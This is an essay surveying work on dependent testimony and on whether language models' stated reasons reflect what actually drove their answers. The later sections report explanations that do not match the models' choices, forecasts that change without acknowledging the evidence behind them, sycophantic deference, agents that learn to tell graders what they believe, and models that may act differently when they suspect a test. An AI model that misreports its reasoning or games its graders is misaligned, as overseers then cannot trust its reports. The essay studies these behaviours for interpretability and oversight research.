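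Barnett concludes that an opinion adds nothing if we could have predicted it with certainty from another one, but some opinions that we can't predict this way also add nothing. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. We can't predict his answer, but once we know Beth's, his is evidence only about the die. Barnett treats this as dependence mixed with noise. Goldman's fraction handles the case directly, because Chad is as likely to agree with Beth when she is wrong as when she is right. It also gives the right result for the chickens and for both of Lackey's cases, so it seems the better test.

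Much of the dispute is then about what to call "dependent". Lackey is right that opinions with a common origin can add support, and Goldman and Barnett are right that some add none. In Bara's model, a reader who exercises some judgement adds a little support, while a copyist adds none. How much a second opinion adds depends on whether the second person could have caught the first one's mistake.

Dependence can even make agreement more valuable. Barnett imagines two contrarians who are each right five times in six and disagree as often as that allows. Both are right two thirds of the time, they split the rest, and they are never wrong together, so when they agree they must be right. Agreement between two independent people with the same accuracy would give us only 96% confidence. A milder version is realistic, for instance when one analyst is strong on accounting and weak on management, and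 the other is the reverse.

We can also learn about a source from its repeated reports. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) describes a result by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann about measuring instruments. If we don't know whether an instrument works, several matching readings make it less likely that the instrument is producing random noise. These readings can be stronger evidence than readings from a different instrument, depending on how reliable we thought the first instrument was to begin with.

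Barnett adds that dependence is a feature of particular opinions, not of people. Chad might copy Beth's answer only when she is very sure of it, and otherwise work out his own. An analyst may do her own research on one firm and rely on the rating report for another, so listeners need more than a general assurance that she works independently.

### A jury of ten million

Jurors' votes can be dependent even when no juror copies another, because all of them have the same evidence. Under Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows, provided that each juror is more likely to be right than wrong and the votes are independent given the truth. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that real juries don't meet the independence condition. Suppose we know that a defendant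 is guilty, and ten jurors have voted to acquit. We should infer that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. If the votes were independent given the truth, we could infer nothing about the eleventh vote from the first ten.

In Dietrich and List's model, jurors' votes are independent only given the evidence. Each juror has a better than even chance of interpreting the evidence as an ideal observer would, but the ideal interpretation can be wrong, as when the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal interpretation, so its chance of being correct approaches the chance that the ideal interpretation is correct.

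For example, suppose the evidence points to the right verdict 90% of the time and each juror interprets it correctly 80% of the time. A single juror is then right 74% of the time, and a majority of eleven is right 89% of the time. No jury, however large, can do better than 90%. If jurors who are right 74% of the time were independent, a majority of eleven would be right 96% of the time, and larger juries would approach certainty.

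If guilt and innocence were equally likely before the trial, a unanimous guilty verdict from ten million of these jurors would leave the probability of guilt at 90%, so a court whose standard of proof was 95% could never convict on such evidence.

In the jury example, adding ten people with the same evidence raised accuracy from 74% to 89%, a substantial gain given that their opinions were dependent. But after that, almost the only way to improve accuracy is to find new evidence.

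Real groups are harder to model because their members also talk to each other. Pilditch and colleagues distinguish between sharing evidence, sharing a background and conferring directly. All three can produce the same correlation between reports, but they can have different effects when circumstances change. Calculating how much evidence the reports provide therefore requires specifying which kind of dependence is present and how strong it is. Pilditch and colleagues argue that Bayesian networks, the usual tool for this calculation, can't represent even a small social network in which sources influence one another. So a listener may need information about sources that no one yet knows how to use.

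### One speaker with many arguments

The same problem arises when a single speaker gives several arguments for one conclusion. An analyst might argue that a firm will default because its cash flow is weak, its interest payments are hard to cover and its credit rating has fallen. If she worked out the first two from the same profit figure, and the rating agency used it too, an error in that figure would undermine all three arguments.

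In an online exchange about whether to rely on one fairly strong argument or many weak ones, the participant who preferred many weak ones gave six for the claim that studying a quantitative subject raises people's earnings. Each had plausible counterarguments, but if each argument has a 50% chance of failing, and they fail independently, all six will fail only about 1.6% of the time. Because some of the counterarguments overlapped, the participant settled for about 90% confidence.

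There is a good case for this approach. If the arguments really are separate, a new objection usually damages only one of them. Someone who relies on a single long argument may have to rethink everything, as the participant had found when their views on important questions kept changing with new evidence.

But the six arguments were less independent than they looked. One was that graduates in quantitative subjects earn more. Another was that conventional wisdom supports the claim, but the participant acknowledged that conventional wisdom probably comes from the same earnings figures. A third was that clever friends who enjoy contradicting conventional wisdom hadn't contradicted it here. They had probably seen or heard about those figures too, so half of the six arguments may have had the same source.

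Critics in the exchange objected that arguments for one conclusion often share a method, an assumption or a social circle. The participant agreed that this was a serious weakness and gave the example of an investor considering a start-up. The sector is growing, the investor's colleagues like it, the project looks good and impressive people are joining the field, but a bubble could explain all of this.

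A shared assumption with even a modest chance of being false can undo most of the benefit of having several arguments. Suppose each of the six arguments still fails half the time, but they all rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, all six fail together. If it is true, each fails independently with probability 0.375, which keeps its overall chance of failure at 50%. The chance that all six fail is now about 20%, up from 1.6% when they were fully independent, and adding a hundred more arguments that rest on the same assumption would not bring it below 20%.

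The participant eventually recommended using both approaches and listing the weak arguments against a claim as well as those for it. Another suggestion was to derive four to eight independent predictions from the claim and check them. This makes it less tempting to collect only favourable arguments, although the predictions can still share an assumption.

People can also count one argument several times by repeating it. In *One Argument Against An Army*, the fictional country of Freedonia suspects its neighbour Sylvania of causing meteor strikes because the meteors fell near the border, Sylvania's stock market behaved oddly beforehand, and its ambassador muttered about "heavenly vengeance". When someone objects that Sylvania has no space programme, a Freedonian recites the three points, decides that three outweigh one, and ends up more convinced than before.

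The Freedonian had already counted those points, so the objection should have lowered his confidence, even if he still thinks Sylvania is probably to blame. Suppose he began with even odds and each of the three points doubled them, bringing them to 8 to 1, or 89%. An objection that halves the odds should bring him down to 80%, and a second one to 67%. But if he multiplies the odds by eight again each time he recites the three points, he will be 97% confident after the first objection and over 99% after the second.

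Someone listening to him faces the same risk. She should give the three points no extra weight when she hears them again, but she first has to recognise them, which is much harder if he rewords them or asks a colleague to present them.

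## Can counterfactual tests show whether a stated reason is the real one?

A counterfactual test changes something that should affect the conclusion if the stated reason is the real one, and checks whether the conclusion changes. For example, an analyst who says a firm will default because its cash flow is weak should forecast differently for an otherwise identical firm with strong cash flow.

The views described so far imply different results for such tests. If stated reasons are a usable guide, someone who has heard the analyst's reasons should predict her other forecasts better than someone who hasn't. If she works out her reasons afterwards from a general theory of why firms default, hearing them may still help, but an explanation from an outsider with the same theory should help just as much.

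### What a stated reason implies

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train language models to be self-consistent, and they give the idea a general form. Take two related inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the answers *y*₁ and *y*₂ that a model gives to them. Let R be a relation between the inputs, and S the relation that should hold between the answers whenever R holds. The consistency score is

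φ(*x*₁, *x*₂, *y*₁, *y*₂) = 1[R(*x*₁, *x*₂) → S(*y*₁, *y*₂)] − 1

The term 1[…] equals 1 if "if R, then S" is true and 0 if it is false, so φ is 0 for a consistent pair of answers and −1 for an inconsistent one. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the condition applies to the average of φ over many sampled answers. For a forecast of whether a firm will default, R might be "the second firm is identical to the first except that its cash flow is healthy", and S might be "the forecasts differ". If a model gives cash flow as its reason but changes its forecast in only seven runs out of ten, its average φ is −0.3.

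To test a chain of thought, researchers create a second input by changing the factors in the prompt that the model's reasoning called decisive. The score is 0 if the reasoning explains how the two answers compare, and −1 otherwise. Pres and colleagues treat stated confidence in a similar way. If a model gives itself a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, about 70% of its repeated answers to that question should be right.

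This condition is an incomplete test of real reasons. It changes only what the speaker mentioned, so it can't reveal that the analyst also relied on an unmentioned credit-rating report. A speaker can also pass by being vague, since "I weighed all the evidence" doesn't imply any particular change. Pres and colleagues recognise a related danger, that training could make a model so cautious that it never contradicts itself. Even a clear reason often doesn't determine what the result of a change should be. The analyst might still forecast default for a firm with healthy cash flow if its managers were bad enough, so someone has to interpret what her explanation implies.

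### Measuring how much an explanation helps

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) has another language model, called the predictor, interpret the explanation. The predictor is given a question, the answer of the model under study, and a slightly different question. It predicts how the model will answer the second question, once without the model's explanation and once with it. The score is based on how much the explanation improves the prediction, so a vague explanation scores nothing. The choice of second question doesn't depend on what the explanation mentions.

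The questions came from seven public datasets. Six required yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave a company, and the seventh contained dilemmas about whom a car should hit. For each question, the researchers found another in the same dataset that differed in at most two features. They preferred real records because invented edits can produce medically implausible patients. They tested 18 models on 1,000 pairs from each dataset, 7,000 in total, using five predictors.

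Their measure is normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The top line is the improvement, and the bottom line is the most that accuracy could have improved. For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them, so

NSG = (0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250) = 0.0955 / 0.2750 ≈ 0.347

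GPT-5.2's explanations removed about 35% of the predictors' errors. All 18 models had positive gains, from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend.

Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models sometimes gave different answers to the same question. Even a predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached a gain of only 77.8%. The actual gain was 35.6%, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

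The averages also hide some bad failures. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

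The stated principle implies continuing both times. A preference for sparing women would explain both choices, but a single pair isn't enough to establish that GPT-5.2 has one. Explanations helped least on dilemmas of this kind, where the average gain was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%, meaning predictors made almost a third more errors with its explanations than without them.

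But concealed bias doesn't seem to explain most of the misleading cases. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to be misleading if the second person differed in education or occupation, but not in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly had trouble describing how they used the facts most relevant to the task.

### Whether an outsider's explanation would do as well

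Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even if it came from someone who didn't know how the model decided. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family. The average gain fell in all five families, most for the GPT-5 family (from 35.9% to 31.7%) and least for Gemma 3 (from 35.0% to 33.2%).

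Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. It is good evidence, but the outsiders' explanations still produced roughly nine tenths of the gain. Most of this result fits Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people explain themselves much as an informed outsider would.

Part of the gain also came from correcting a bias: without an explanation, the predictors often predicted a changed answer because the question had changed. When the model's answer had stayed the same, the predictor gpt-oss-20b predicted a change 35.4% of the time without the explanation and 18.2% with it. Text that merely made the first answer look well supported might have had some of this effect. Explanations helped the more accurate predictors less, raising accuracy from 79.4% to 84.2% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 65.0% to 76.9% for Qwen3-32B.

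*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that explanations also helped human participants predict a model's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised the accuracy of language models used as judges by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. Justifications written after the answer worked slightly better than chains of thought.

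*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), which used questions about Wikipedia passages, found the reverse order. Llama-3-8B's chain of thought raised the share of its answers that a judge predicted exactly by 24.0 points, while its later justifications raised it by only 3.2. But the same chain of thought also added 18.2 points on average when the judge had to predict *other* models' answers. Reasoning about a passage reveals what the passage contains, which helps a reader predict any model's answers to questions about it.

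Predictors can sometimes succeed without using explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how a classifier would label texts, such as which profession it would assign to a biography. The classifier labelled half of the test texts correctly, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors scored above 70% when they were given only a task description and the category names, with none of the classifier's answers. They must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, even if they also matched every correct label. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

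Hiding the categories behind labels such as "Class_0" makes predictors learn what each label means, but Poché and colleagues show that it also creates another shortcut. They wrote a dummy explanation that revealed that Class_0 was "surgeon" but contained nothing about how the classifier recognised surgeons. It scored higher than any of the real explanation methods in the comparison.

Mayne and colleagues avoid the first problem by subtracting the score that predictors reach without an explanation. The second is harder to avoid, because an explanation can always raise the score by helping with the task. The best safeguard is to compare it with an outsider's explanation, which can contain the same sort of help. By that comparison, self-knowledge accounts for only 2 to 4 percentage points of an average gain of 30% to 36%.

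### Finding causes by editing prompts

Researchers can also look for the cause of an answer themselves, without asking the model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated this in a pipeline called CHIVE, which has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. **Screen.** Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that appears in at least 30% of the answers to a prompt. It writes a yes-or-no question for recognising that behaviour.
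3. **Investigate.** An agent thinks of possible causes, edits the prompt to test each one, and collects 30 new answers after each edit. A separate model applies the same yes-or-no question to every answer.
4. **Verify.** A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers discard investigations with low scores.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. Given 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote that it returns 2 to 9. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

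Further edits narrowed down the cause. Replacing either name alone removed most of the errors, so the problem depended on the two names together. With the names "upper" and "lower", Gemma still made the error 57% of the time. Removing the rest of the script made little difference, which ruled out the surrounding code as the cause. Adding a comment that explained what the parameters really did helped only a little. Gemma usually traced the arithmetic correctly before stating the wrong range, so a reader relying on its written steps would have expected the correct range.

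Karvonen and colleagues relied only on the measured effects of the edits, not on the agent's explanations, because an explanation can fit every experiment and still miss something. From each investigation they took up to four claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it had changed the rate by at most 15. The false claims were also plausible, since the agent had thought them worth testing.

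They then asked whether three interpretability tools that read the target model's activations could help a predictor tell true claims from false ones. Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about activations, natural-language autoencoders describe activations in words, and sparse autoencoders break them down into labelled features. The table gives the chance that a predictor rated a true claim about Gemma as more probable than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

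| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also did not help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Their output usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims examined.

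Without that connection, a description can mislead. In a request to the streaming site Twitch, Gemma filled in the channel name "xqc", which it had copied from a different tool's default setting. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor inferred that Gemma had chosen a well-known name and wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

The same kinds of tools have done well in earlier tests where researchers had trained a model to hide something, such as a secret word. The tools could identify the secret because it appeared in the activations but not in the prompt. In an ordinary conversation, whatever caused the answer is usually in the prompt already, so finding it in the activations doesn't show that it affected the answer.

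### Why explanations helped in one study but not the other

Karvonen and colleagues also gave predictors the target models' own explanations of their behaviour. None of the five predictors, which ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, became more accurate with these explanations. Mayne and colleagues had measured a gain of 29% for Qwen3-8B, which was also one of Karvonen and colleagues' target models, so the choice of target model can't be the main reason for the difference.

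Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference in results comes from the tasks. A patient's record in the other study had only a few features, and each test changed one or two of them, so an explanation that named the most important features was relevant to most of the tests. A conversation can contain hundreds of words, and the model's explanation may well omit the phrase that the researchers edit. The false claims were also hypotheses that a capable investigator had found promising, so an explanation that named something plausible was not enough to distinguish them from the true ones.

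The screening step probably mattered too, because it selected behaviour that had surprised another model. Chest pain is an obvious reason to diagnose heart disease, but few people would guess that a parameter's name had caused a mistake in arithmetic. If models explain themselves largely from general knowledge, as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do, their explanations should help in routine cases and fail in unusual ones, which is roughly what the two studies found. This is a problem for a client, who most needs an explanation when a forecast surprises her.

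### Training models to explain themselves

If a good explanation lets others predict a model's behaviour, developers can reward models for giving such explanations. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) had a model answer a question and a changed version of it. A second model read the reasoning behind the first answer and tried to predict the first model's answer to the changed version. If the prediction was wrong, the first model had up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning so that the prediction succeeded. Training then made the model more likely to produce the successful versions and less likely to produce the failed ones.

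This worked well when the changed version of the question left out a planted cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion. On one set of logic questions, the share of cue-driven answers that the second model could identify rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. In another example, the user described eating her husband's last donut and said she saw nothing wrong with it. Before training, the model agreed with her without mentioning her opinion. Afterwards, it wrote that it would normally judge the act wrong but added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." It still deferred to her because the training rewarded it for admitting the influence, not for resisting it.

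The improvement was much smaller when the changed questions were related ones on the same topic. Hase and Potts summarise the gains as 35 points for planted cues and 2 for these more general changes. On two of the four datasets, the smaller improvement came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from better reasoning. The score for detecting a cue's influence rose only from 53% to 57% when the cue argued *against* an answer, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% when it argued for one. Training on planted cues did not help with the general changes, nor did training on the general changes help with planted cues. The models seem to have learned to report one kind of influence, not their reasons in general.

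Karvonen and colleagues got broader results by training on their own experiments. They showed a model one of its conversations and asked whether an edit would change its behaviour, yes or no. After about 40,000 examples, two Qwen models predicted the effects of edits in new conversations about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from the same text. The Qwen models also got better at judging whether a planted hint had changed their answers, although the training hadn't targeted hints.

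This doesn't show that the models had learned to look inside themselves. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same was true with the roles reversed. Each model may have learned only how Qwen or Llama tends to behave, which another model can learn too. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for a model's own explanations, so the question isn't settled, but neither study suggests that self-knowledge helps much so far.

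Training the models to explain their behaviour in words gave mixed results. The explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. When the trained Qwen3-8B had agreed with a user's opinion, it cited that opinion as the reason about equally often whether the opinion had changed its answer (84% of cases) or had made no real difference (82%).

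Pres and colleagues point out that a developer can train a model either to describe its behaviour accurately or to behave as it describes. If GPT-5.2 had learned never to swerve when the numbers were equal, its stated principle would have predicted its choices. A client may be happy with either method, as long as the reasons she hears guide the model's behaviour by the time she relies on them.

### Whether different tests agree

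Researchers call all of these tests of faithfulness, but a model can do well on one and badly on another. *Lie to Me* showed that the grading method affects how often models seem to acknowledge hints. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), the models' faithfulness ranking also depended on which of three methods graded the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two tests of explanations on a set of commonsense questions disagreed on 48% of the explanations on average, almost as often as two coin tosses would.

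Tests of similarity can also give different results from tests of causation. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) measures how much the concepts active inside a model when it answers overlap with those active when it reasons in writing, and how much those concepts affect the answer. The two measures were only weakly related, and in some early layers the relation was negative. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), one measure of whether the reasoning was necessary for the answer ranked two models in the opposite order from an outside criterion.

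*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) reports that training a model to do better on one test that alters the text doesn't always improve its results on others. Training on tests that alter the model's parameters improved results on other tests more reliably.

Measures agree more when they differ only in how they calculate a score from the same interventions. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), three such measures had pairwise correlations of at least 0.67. So a faithfulness score means little without a description of what the researchers changed and what they counted as disclosure.

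A failed test can also be ambiguous. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) removed medical concepts that models had cited and checked whether the answers changed. Removing these concepts had less effect on correct answers (average score 0.212) than on incorrect ones (0.398), and less effect when a model answered more consistently.

One explanation is that the models gave worse reasons for their better answers. Another is overdetermination, since a model that diagnoses a disease reliably may be able to do so from any of several symptoms.

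Bolla and colleagues also found that pairs of models could agree on answers while sharing only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. If those concepts had little influence on the answers, the models may have relied on the same things despite citing different ones. A client could then easily mistake their agreement for independent support, like that of two analysts who reach the same forecast from different evidence.

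### What behaviour can't settle

Counterfactual tests are good at finding which premises an agent relies on. If an analyst's forecasts change with cash flow, as she says they do, and don't change with other facts, a client has good reason to think she relies on cash flow. But this doesn't show how she gets from the cash flow to the forecast. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of adding 36 and 59 by carrying the one would let a reader predict its answer to any other sum it gets right. The account would therefore pass a counterfactual test, even though it doesn't describe how the model did the addition.

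Behavioural tests also can't show which of two premises an agent relies on if the two always change together. Firms with weak cash flow tend to have poor credit ratings, so an analyst who looks only at ratings could claim to rely on cash flow and pass many tests of that claim. To expose this, the client would need to test her on a firm with healthy cash flow and a poor rating. Mayne and colleagues had good reasons to use real records, but those contain few such combinations. The client could invent a firm, but it may look so odd that the analyst treats it differently from a real one.

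Finally, passing a test is evidence about how a model behaves in similar conditions. Mayne and colleagues describe their measure as an average, which may not be enough where a single misleading explanation could do serious harm. The models they tested had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and it is an open question whether the results would hold for a model that did. Such a model could act in line with its stated reasons whenever it suspected a test, and the researchers occasionally saw signs that a model had recognised it was being tested.

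## Can an agent's internal state show what it relied on?

Researchers can record every activation in a language model while it works, but they can't look inside a human analyst's head to see whether she based her forecast on the accounts or the credit-rating report. To show that a model relied on the rating report, they would have to find the report's verdict in the activations, and not just something that tends to accompany it, such as a gloomy tone in the prompt. They would also have to show that changing the verdict inside the model changes the forecast.

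*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards, each a matter of degree, for treating a representation inside a model as a belief. The representation should be accurate on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. It should be coherent, so that rephrasing a sentence doesn't change whether it is represented as true, but negating it does. It should be uniform, meaning that the model encodes truth in the same way for cities as for numbers. And the model should use it to produce its output.

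High accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe detects truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true sentences, such as "Paris is the capital of France", from false ones. The probes did very well, but the examples contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had picked up something that coincided with truth only in the original examples. Coherence alone isn't enough either, because other properties, such as being believed by most Westerners, are just as coherent.

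Even if a model meets all four standards, its reason for giving a particular answer may be unclear. The model's belief that the firm's cash flow is weak might guide many of its outputs but play no part in today's forecast.

### Why rewarding correct answers may not produce honest ones

It would be simpler to train a model to report its beliefs and then ask it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies how far this can work, using causal influence diagrams, which are networks of variables with arrows from causes to effects. The variables include facts about the world, the agent's decisions, and the scores that training rewards. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent sees that variable before deciding.

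In the main example, an AI system reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects all three but is latent for the developers, meaning they have no record of it and so can't directly reward correct answers about it.

Friedl and colleagues give the agent its own diagram, which may differ from the true one. Suppose the question is about a variable Y, and the agent sees some observations *o*. Its answer *y* is honest if, for every other possible value *y*′,

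P(Y = *y* | *o*) ≥ P(Y = *y*′ | *o*)

where P is the probability according to the agent's own diagram. So an honest answer is the agent's best guess, and a truthful answer is one that is actually correct.

They prove three main results:

- If an agent is capable enough and its observations are sufficient to identify the right answer, honest and truthful answers coincide. Rewarding truth then rewards honesty.
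- If the person who grades the answers makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will learn to give the answers the grader believes. An agent that checks code, for instance, would learn to approve the kinds of bug its grader misses.
- Even if the grader makes no mistakes during training, training may still produce an agent that predicts the grader's verdicts. That agent and an honest one earn the same reward until they meet a case that the grader would get wrong.

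The last result applies to any training method that has no preference between equally capable agents. It shows only that dishonesty is possible, and a method that also used information about the agent's internals might avoid it. The proofs also idealise the situation by assuming that the agent and developers divide the world into the same variables, that the agent can't be wrong about what it observes, and that a fully capable agent acts optimally however its environment changes. The first two results also assume that the agent's answers affect only its reward.

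The definition of honesty covers an agent's conclusions but not its reasons. An analyst who forecasts default because she thinks it is the more likely outcome is honest by this definition, whatever reasons she gives. Asking what she relied on means asking what caused her decision, but Friedl and colleagues ask only about the values of variables and leave causal questions for later work.

### Forecasts that change when the reasoning doesn't

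*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model whose work resembles the analyst's. The model reads a question about a future event along with several news articles, reasons in writing, and gives an answer with a probability that the answer is right.

The researchers took 354 questions and removed one article at a time, making 1,303 removals. For each removal, they compared the model's average stated probability over three runs with its average when it had every article. They also checked whether the wording of the reasoning had changed more than it usually did between runs on the same prompt. In 460 cases the probability moved by more than 5 percentage points, and in 107 of these (23%) the wording changed no more than usual. Across all removals, the correlation between the change in probability and the change in wording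 was only 0.22.

The 23% is a rough estimate. With three runs per prompt, some 5-point shifts will be due to chance. The wording measure counts shared words and characters, so it could miss a change to one crucial sentence. But reasoning that did change may still never have mentioned the article.

The model acknowledged evidence much more often when the researchers had added it. They inserted a misleading article into the prompts for 489 questions. The model followed and cited the article in 81% of cases, and followed it without mentioning it on only 12 questions. An invented article that points to a particular answer probably stands out more than one ordinary report among five.

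Sarfati and colleagues then used probes to test whether the forecaster's activations revealed what its text left out. They had the forecaster answer about 52,000 questions once each, and a language model marked the answers right or wrong. They trained each probe to predict, from the activations in one layer, whether the forecaster's answer would be right. They left the forecaster unchanged and did not train the probes to recognise which articles it was using.

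Across removals and insertions, changes in the probe's output correlated with changes in the stated probability at 0.57. The two moved in the same direction in 84% of cases, and in 79% of the 107 cases where the reasoning hadn't changed. The 0.57 is not quite comparable with the 0.22, which covers only the removals.

The probe that Sarfati and colleagues call a lie detector is closer to a second measure of confidence. The stated probability and the probe both estimate whether the answer is right, so an article that makes a question easier should raise both. Removing an article from the prompt showed that the forecast depended on it. The probe's reading of the original prompt alone couldn't show which of the five articles had mattered.

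This kind of probe is useful for measuring confidence. When the model's stated confidence was about 93%, it was right 70% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9.3 percentage points for the model's stated confidence and 4.4 for the best-calibrated type of probe. A client could use a probe to decide how much weight to give a forecast, even without learning the reasons for it.

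In another experiment, the researchers made a larger, 32-billion-parameter model answer without reasoning first. Its immediate answer matched the one it most often gave after reasoning on 67% of the main test questions, and on 56% and 64% of two other sets. Its confidence was also nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.90 on the main set, where reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and led to the same wrong answer in 72%.

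So most of these forecasts were largely settled before the written reasoning began. This doesn't make the stated reasons false, and neither do the early answers that Boppana and colleagues found. In the forecasting study, the researchers removed articles only for the smaller model, so they didn't show that an unmentioned article had fixed an answer in advance.

### Agents that give in to a majority

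An agent that drops its answer after hearing its peers may have changed its mind or only what it says. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for the difference in the agents' activations, using two-step questions. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is, a model first has to identify Spain. Ni and Zou call this unstated middle step the bridge.

The agent first answers alone. Then several scripted peers all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and a moderator asks the agent to answer again. The design follows Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, in which actors gave wrong answers to test whether a real participant would go along. Nobody in the transcript mentions Spain, so if Spain shows up in the agent's activations, the agent must have supplied it.

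To find the bridge, Ni and Zou read the activations at the point where the second answer begins. An older method, the logit lens, treats the activations of a middle layer as if they came from the last one and converts them directly into a score for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. This can fail because middle layers may encode information differently. The Jacobian lens first translates the activations. If *h*ₗ stands for the activations at layer *l* and *h*ₗₐₛₜ for those at the last layer, it multiplies *h*ₗ by the matrix

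Jₗ = average of ∂*h*ₗₐₛₜ / ∂*h*ₗ

Each entry is the effect of a small change in one number at layer *l* on one number at the last layer, averaged over a large sample of ordinary text. The result is an estimate of which words the activations make the model more likely to say.

The bridge score is the share of readings in which the bridge is among the top 100 entries in a vocabulary of at least 128,000, minus the same share for an unrelated bridge that appears nowhere in the transcript. Ni and Zou fixed the layers for each model before running its final tests. The table gives the results with three peers, and its bridge scores cover only the agents that gave in.

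| Model | Gave in | Bridge score | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Bridge score, earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, agents that gave in often still represented their original bridge. The logit lens scored at most 0.06 on the same cases.

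An agent could have inferred the bridge, Spain, from its own earlier answer, since "Madrid" was still in the transcript. To rule this out, Ni and Zou replaced that answer with a note showing only that the agent had answered. The bridge then appeared in all four models, including Llama, so they could work it out from the question alone while stating the majority's answer. Hiding the answer also raised the share of questions on which Qwen3.5-4B gave in to the majority from 8% to 89%. The value of an agent's agreement can therefore depend on whether it can see its earlier answer.

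A low score doesn't show that an agent has abandoned its premise. The agent may have been told what to say, in which case it doesn't need to work out its own answer. In a separate check, a coordinator told the agents to state a particular answer whatever they believed. Scores fell to 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less for the other models, though nobody had given the agents a reason to change their minds.

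The signal was also often faint. When a bridge had to be among the top 10 entries instead of the top 100, the score was 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and zero for the others. With three of the models, no agent gave in on questions about capitals like the one above, so their results come from questions about people's birthplaces and universities.

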